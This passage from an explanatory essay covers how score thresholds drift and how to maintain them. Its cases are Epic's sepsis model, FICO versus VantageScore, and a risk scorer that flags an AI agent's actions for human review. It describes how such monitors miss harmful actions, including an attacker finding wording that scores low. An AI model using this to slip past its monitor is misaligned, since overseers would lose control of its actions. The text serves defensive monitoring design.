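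The same thing can happen to an agent's risk score. Suppose reviewers stop most of the dangerous commands they see, and the designer retrains the scorer on the damage that occurred. The stopped commands will look harmless in the new data, so the next version will give such commands lower scores and more of them will run. The training labels should record what a command would have done if nobody had intervened.

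### A sepsis cut-off in another hospital

A threshold can also fail when people use the same scorer on different cases. Epic, which sells hospital record software, offers a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flags were correct.

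Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined it by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. The score's accuracy also varied with the patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports a later comparison in which the score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for more than 900,000 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results was due to real differences between sites rather than chance.

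Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It ranked patients clearly better than the first version, but it produced a great many alerts, few of which were correct, and results still varied widely between institutions.

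The thresholds also changed. Studies of the first version used 5, 6 or 8, while Epic suggested starting at 25 when evaluating the second. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that the new score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a probability, and that each health system chooses its own threshold after local tests. The researchers ran the model in "silent" mode, scoring patients without showing staff the results, which is a simple precaution any designer can copy. But because the model is adapted to each hospital, a 25 may mean something different in each one, so hospitals can't safely borrow each other's thresholds.

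### Two credit scores with the same range

FICO and its main competitor, VantageScore, both report credit scores from 300 to 850, but the same number can correspond to different odds of repayment on each scale. One borrower can have 690 on one and 715 on the other, so a lender that accepts both scores needs a table of observed default rates for each.

This is now a practical problem in the American mortgage market. In July 2025, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders selling loans to the two companies could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the older FICO score. In November 2025, Fannie Mae also dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that its own underwriting software assesses. That removed one cut-off that would have needed converting, but credit scores still affect the fees lenders pay.

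Even a perfect conversion table between two scores would not keep a threshold valid if lenders could pick the higher score for each borrower. Suppose both scores are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher of the two would be about 11 points too high on average. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment, an 11-point error overstates those odds by nearly 50%. The buyer of the loans can prevent this by requiring each lender to choose one score in advance and use it for every borrower.

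### Maintaining a threshold

#### Fixed versions and a reference set

The designer should record everything that can change a score: the scorer's exact version, its instructions, the scale and any correction applied afterwards. They should also keep a reference set, which for the agent could be 5,000 logged actions with the context the scorer reads. The scorer rates this set again every week and before any update. For benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues likewise recommend rescoring a control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring everything if the control results have changed.

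Most of the reference set should be a random sample of actions. If the designer picks actions for their high scores, the next version will probably score them lower even if it is no more lenient overall. A separate group of known harmful actions can show whether the scorer still catches them. Comparing the reference set with live traffic helps to locate a change:

| Scores on the reference set | Share of live actions flagged | Likely explanation |
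|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No visible change, though misses may have risen |
| Same | Different | The agent's actions have changed |
| Different | Different | The scorer has changed, and perhaps the actions too |
| Different | Same | Two changes have cancelled out, or the scores moved away from the threshold |

Language models can give the same case slightly different scores on different runs, so the designer needs to know how much scores usually vary before treating a small shift as evidence that the model or the cases have changed.

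#### Moving the threshold to a new version

When a new version of the model arrives, both versions should score the same recent actions, with the new one in silent mode. The designer can then set the new threshold so that it flags as many actions as the old one, or so that the actions just reaching it have the same observed risk as those just reaching the old one. These two rules select the same actions if both versions rank the actions in the same order, but differ if the new version ranks them better or worse.

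Suppose that threshold A, which flags 585 of the agent's actions a day, sits where the observed risk is 2%, because the overseer considers a miss as bad as 50 reviews. A new version with a scale of 0 to 100 separates harmful actions better, with these invented results:

| New score | Actions a day | Harmful | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or above | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 50 to 69 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
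| 40 to 49 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 30 to 39 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 20 to 29 | 185 | 1 | 0.5% |

A threshold of 20 still flags 585 actions. But the observed risk falls to 2% at a score of about 30, so the threshold under the rule of equal risk is about 30.

| | Old version at A | New version, equal flags (20) | New version, equal risk (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 585 | 585 | 400 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 5 | 6 |
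| Combined cost, in reviews | 1,085 | 835 | 700 |

Both thresholds improve on the old system, but the lower one adds 185 reviews to catch one more harmful action, nearly four times as many as the overseer said a catch was worth. Equal risk is therefore the better rule when the overseer chose the threshold by weighing reviews against catches. Equal flags suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, and it needs no labels, whereas estimating the risk near a threshold takes many.

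A sensible compromise is to start with the threshold that flags the same number of actions as before, mark it as provisional, and adjust it once there are enough labels. A platform leaving Perspective at the end of December may have no better option.

#### Watching flags and audits

Between updates, the number of flags gives the quickest warning that a threshold may no longer be valid. If the agent's actions were independent, threshold A would flag between about 540 and 630 of them on most days. Real actions come in bursts, so the designer should set the warning limits from past logs. The designer should also count flags separately for each kind of action, because a rise in flagged deletions can hide a fall in flagged messages.

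Misses are hard to detect from flag counts. If an attacker finds a wording that always gets a low score, the number of flags may not change. The random audit of one in fifty allowed actions would reveal such misses, but only slowly. At threshold A it finds about four harmful actions every 20 days, and if misses doubled it would find about eight. An alarm set to go off at eight or more would do so by chance in about 5% of 20-day periods with no increase in misses, and would still fail to detect a doubling nearly half the time.

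Planted cases reveal a drop in detection faster. If the designer submits 50 known harmful commands to the scorer each day without running them, the scorer should flag about 45, and a drop to 35 would be obvious on the first day. These commands only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so the designer should regularly add new ones from the audits and from reported incidents.

#### Returning the choice to the overseer

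The designer can handle a simple change of scale alone, if the same actions pass before and after. A better scorer gives the overseer a new choice. In the example, they could have 585 reviews and 5 misses, or 400 reviews and 6 misses. They could also raise the threshold to 40 and have 300 reviews and 9 misses, which roughly halves the reviewers' work and still misses fewer harmful actions than before. An overseer whose reviewers are exhausted might prefer that, even though it is slightly worse by the overseer's earlier ratio.

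The overseer should also decide again if the score starts to predict a different event, as the blood-pressure score did when it began to include heart failure, or if the burden shifts between groups of people. To avoid a meeting after every update, the overseer can approve limits in advance. For example, the designer may move the threshold without asking as long as the expected number of reviews stays within 10% of the current number and the audits and planted cases show no rise in misses. Outside those limits, the old version keeps flagging actions and the new one stays in silent mode until the overseer compares the options and picks one.
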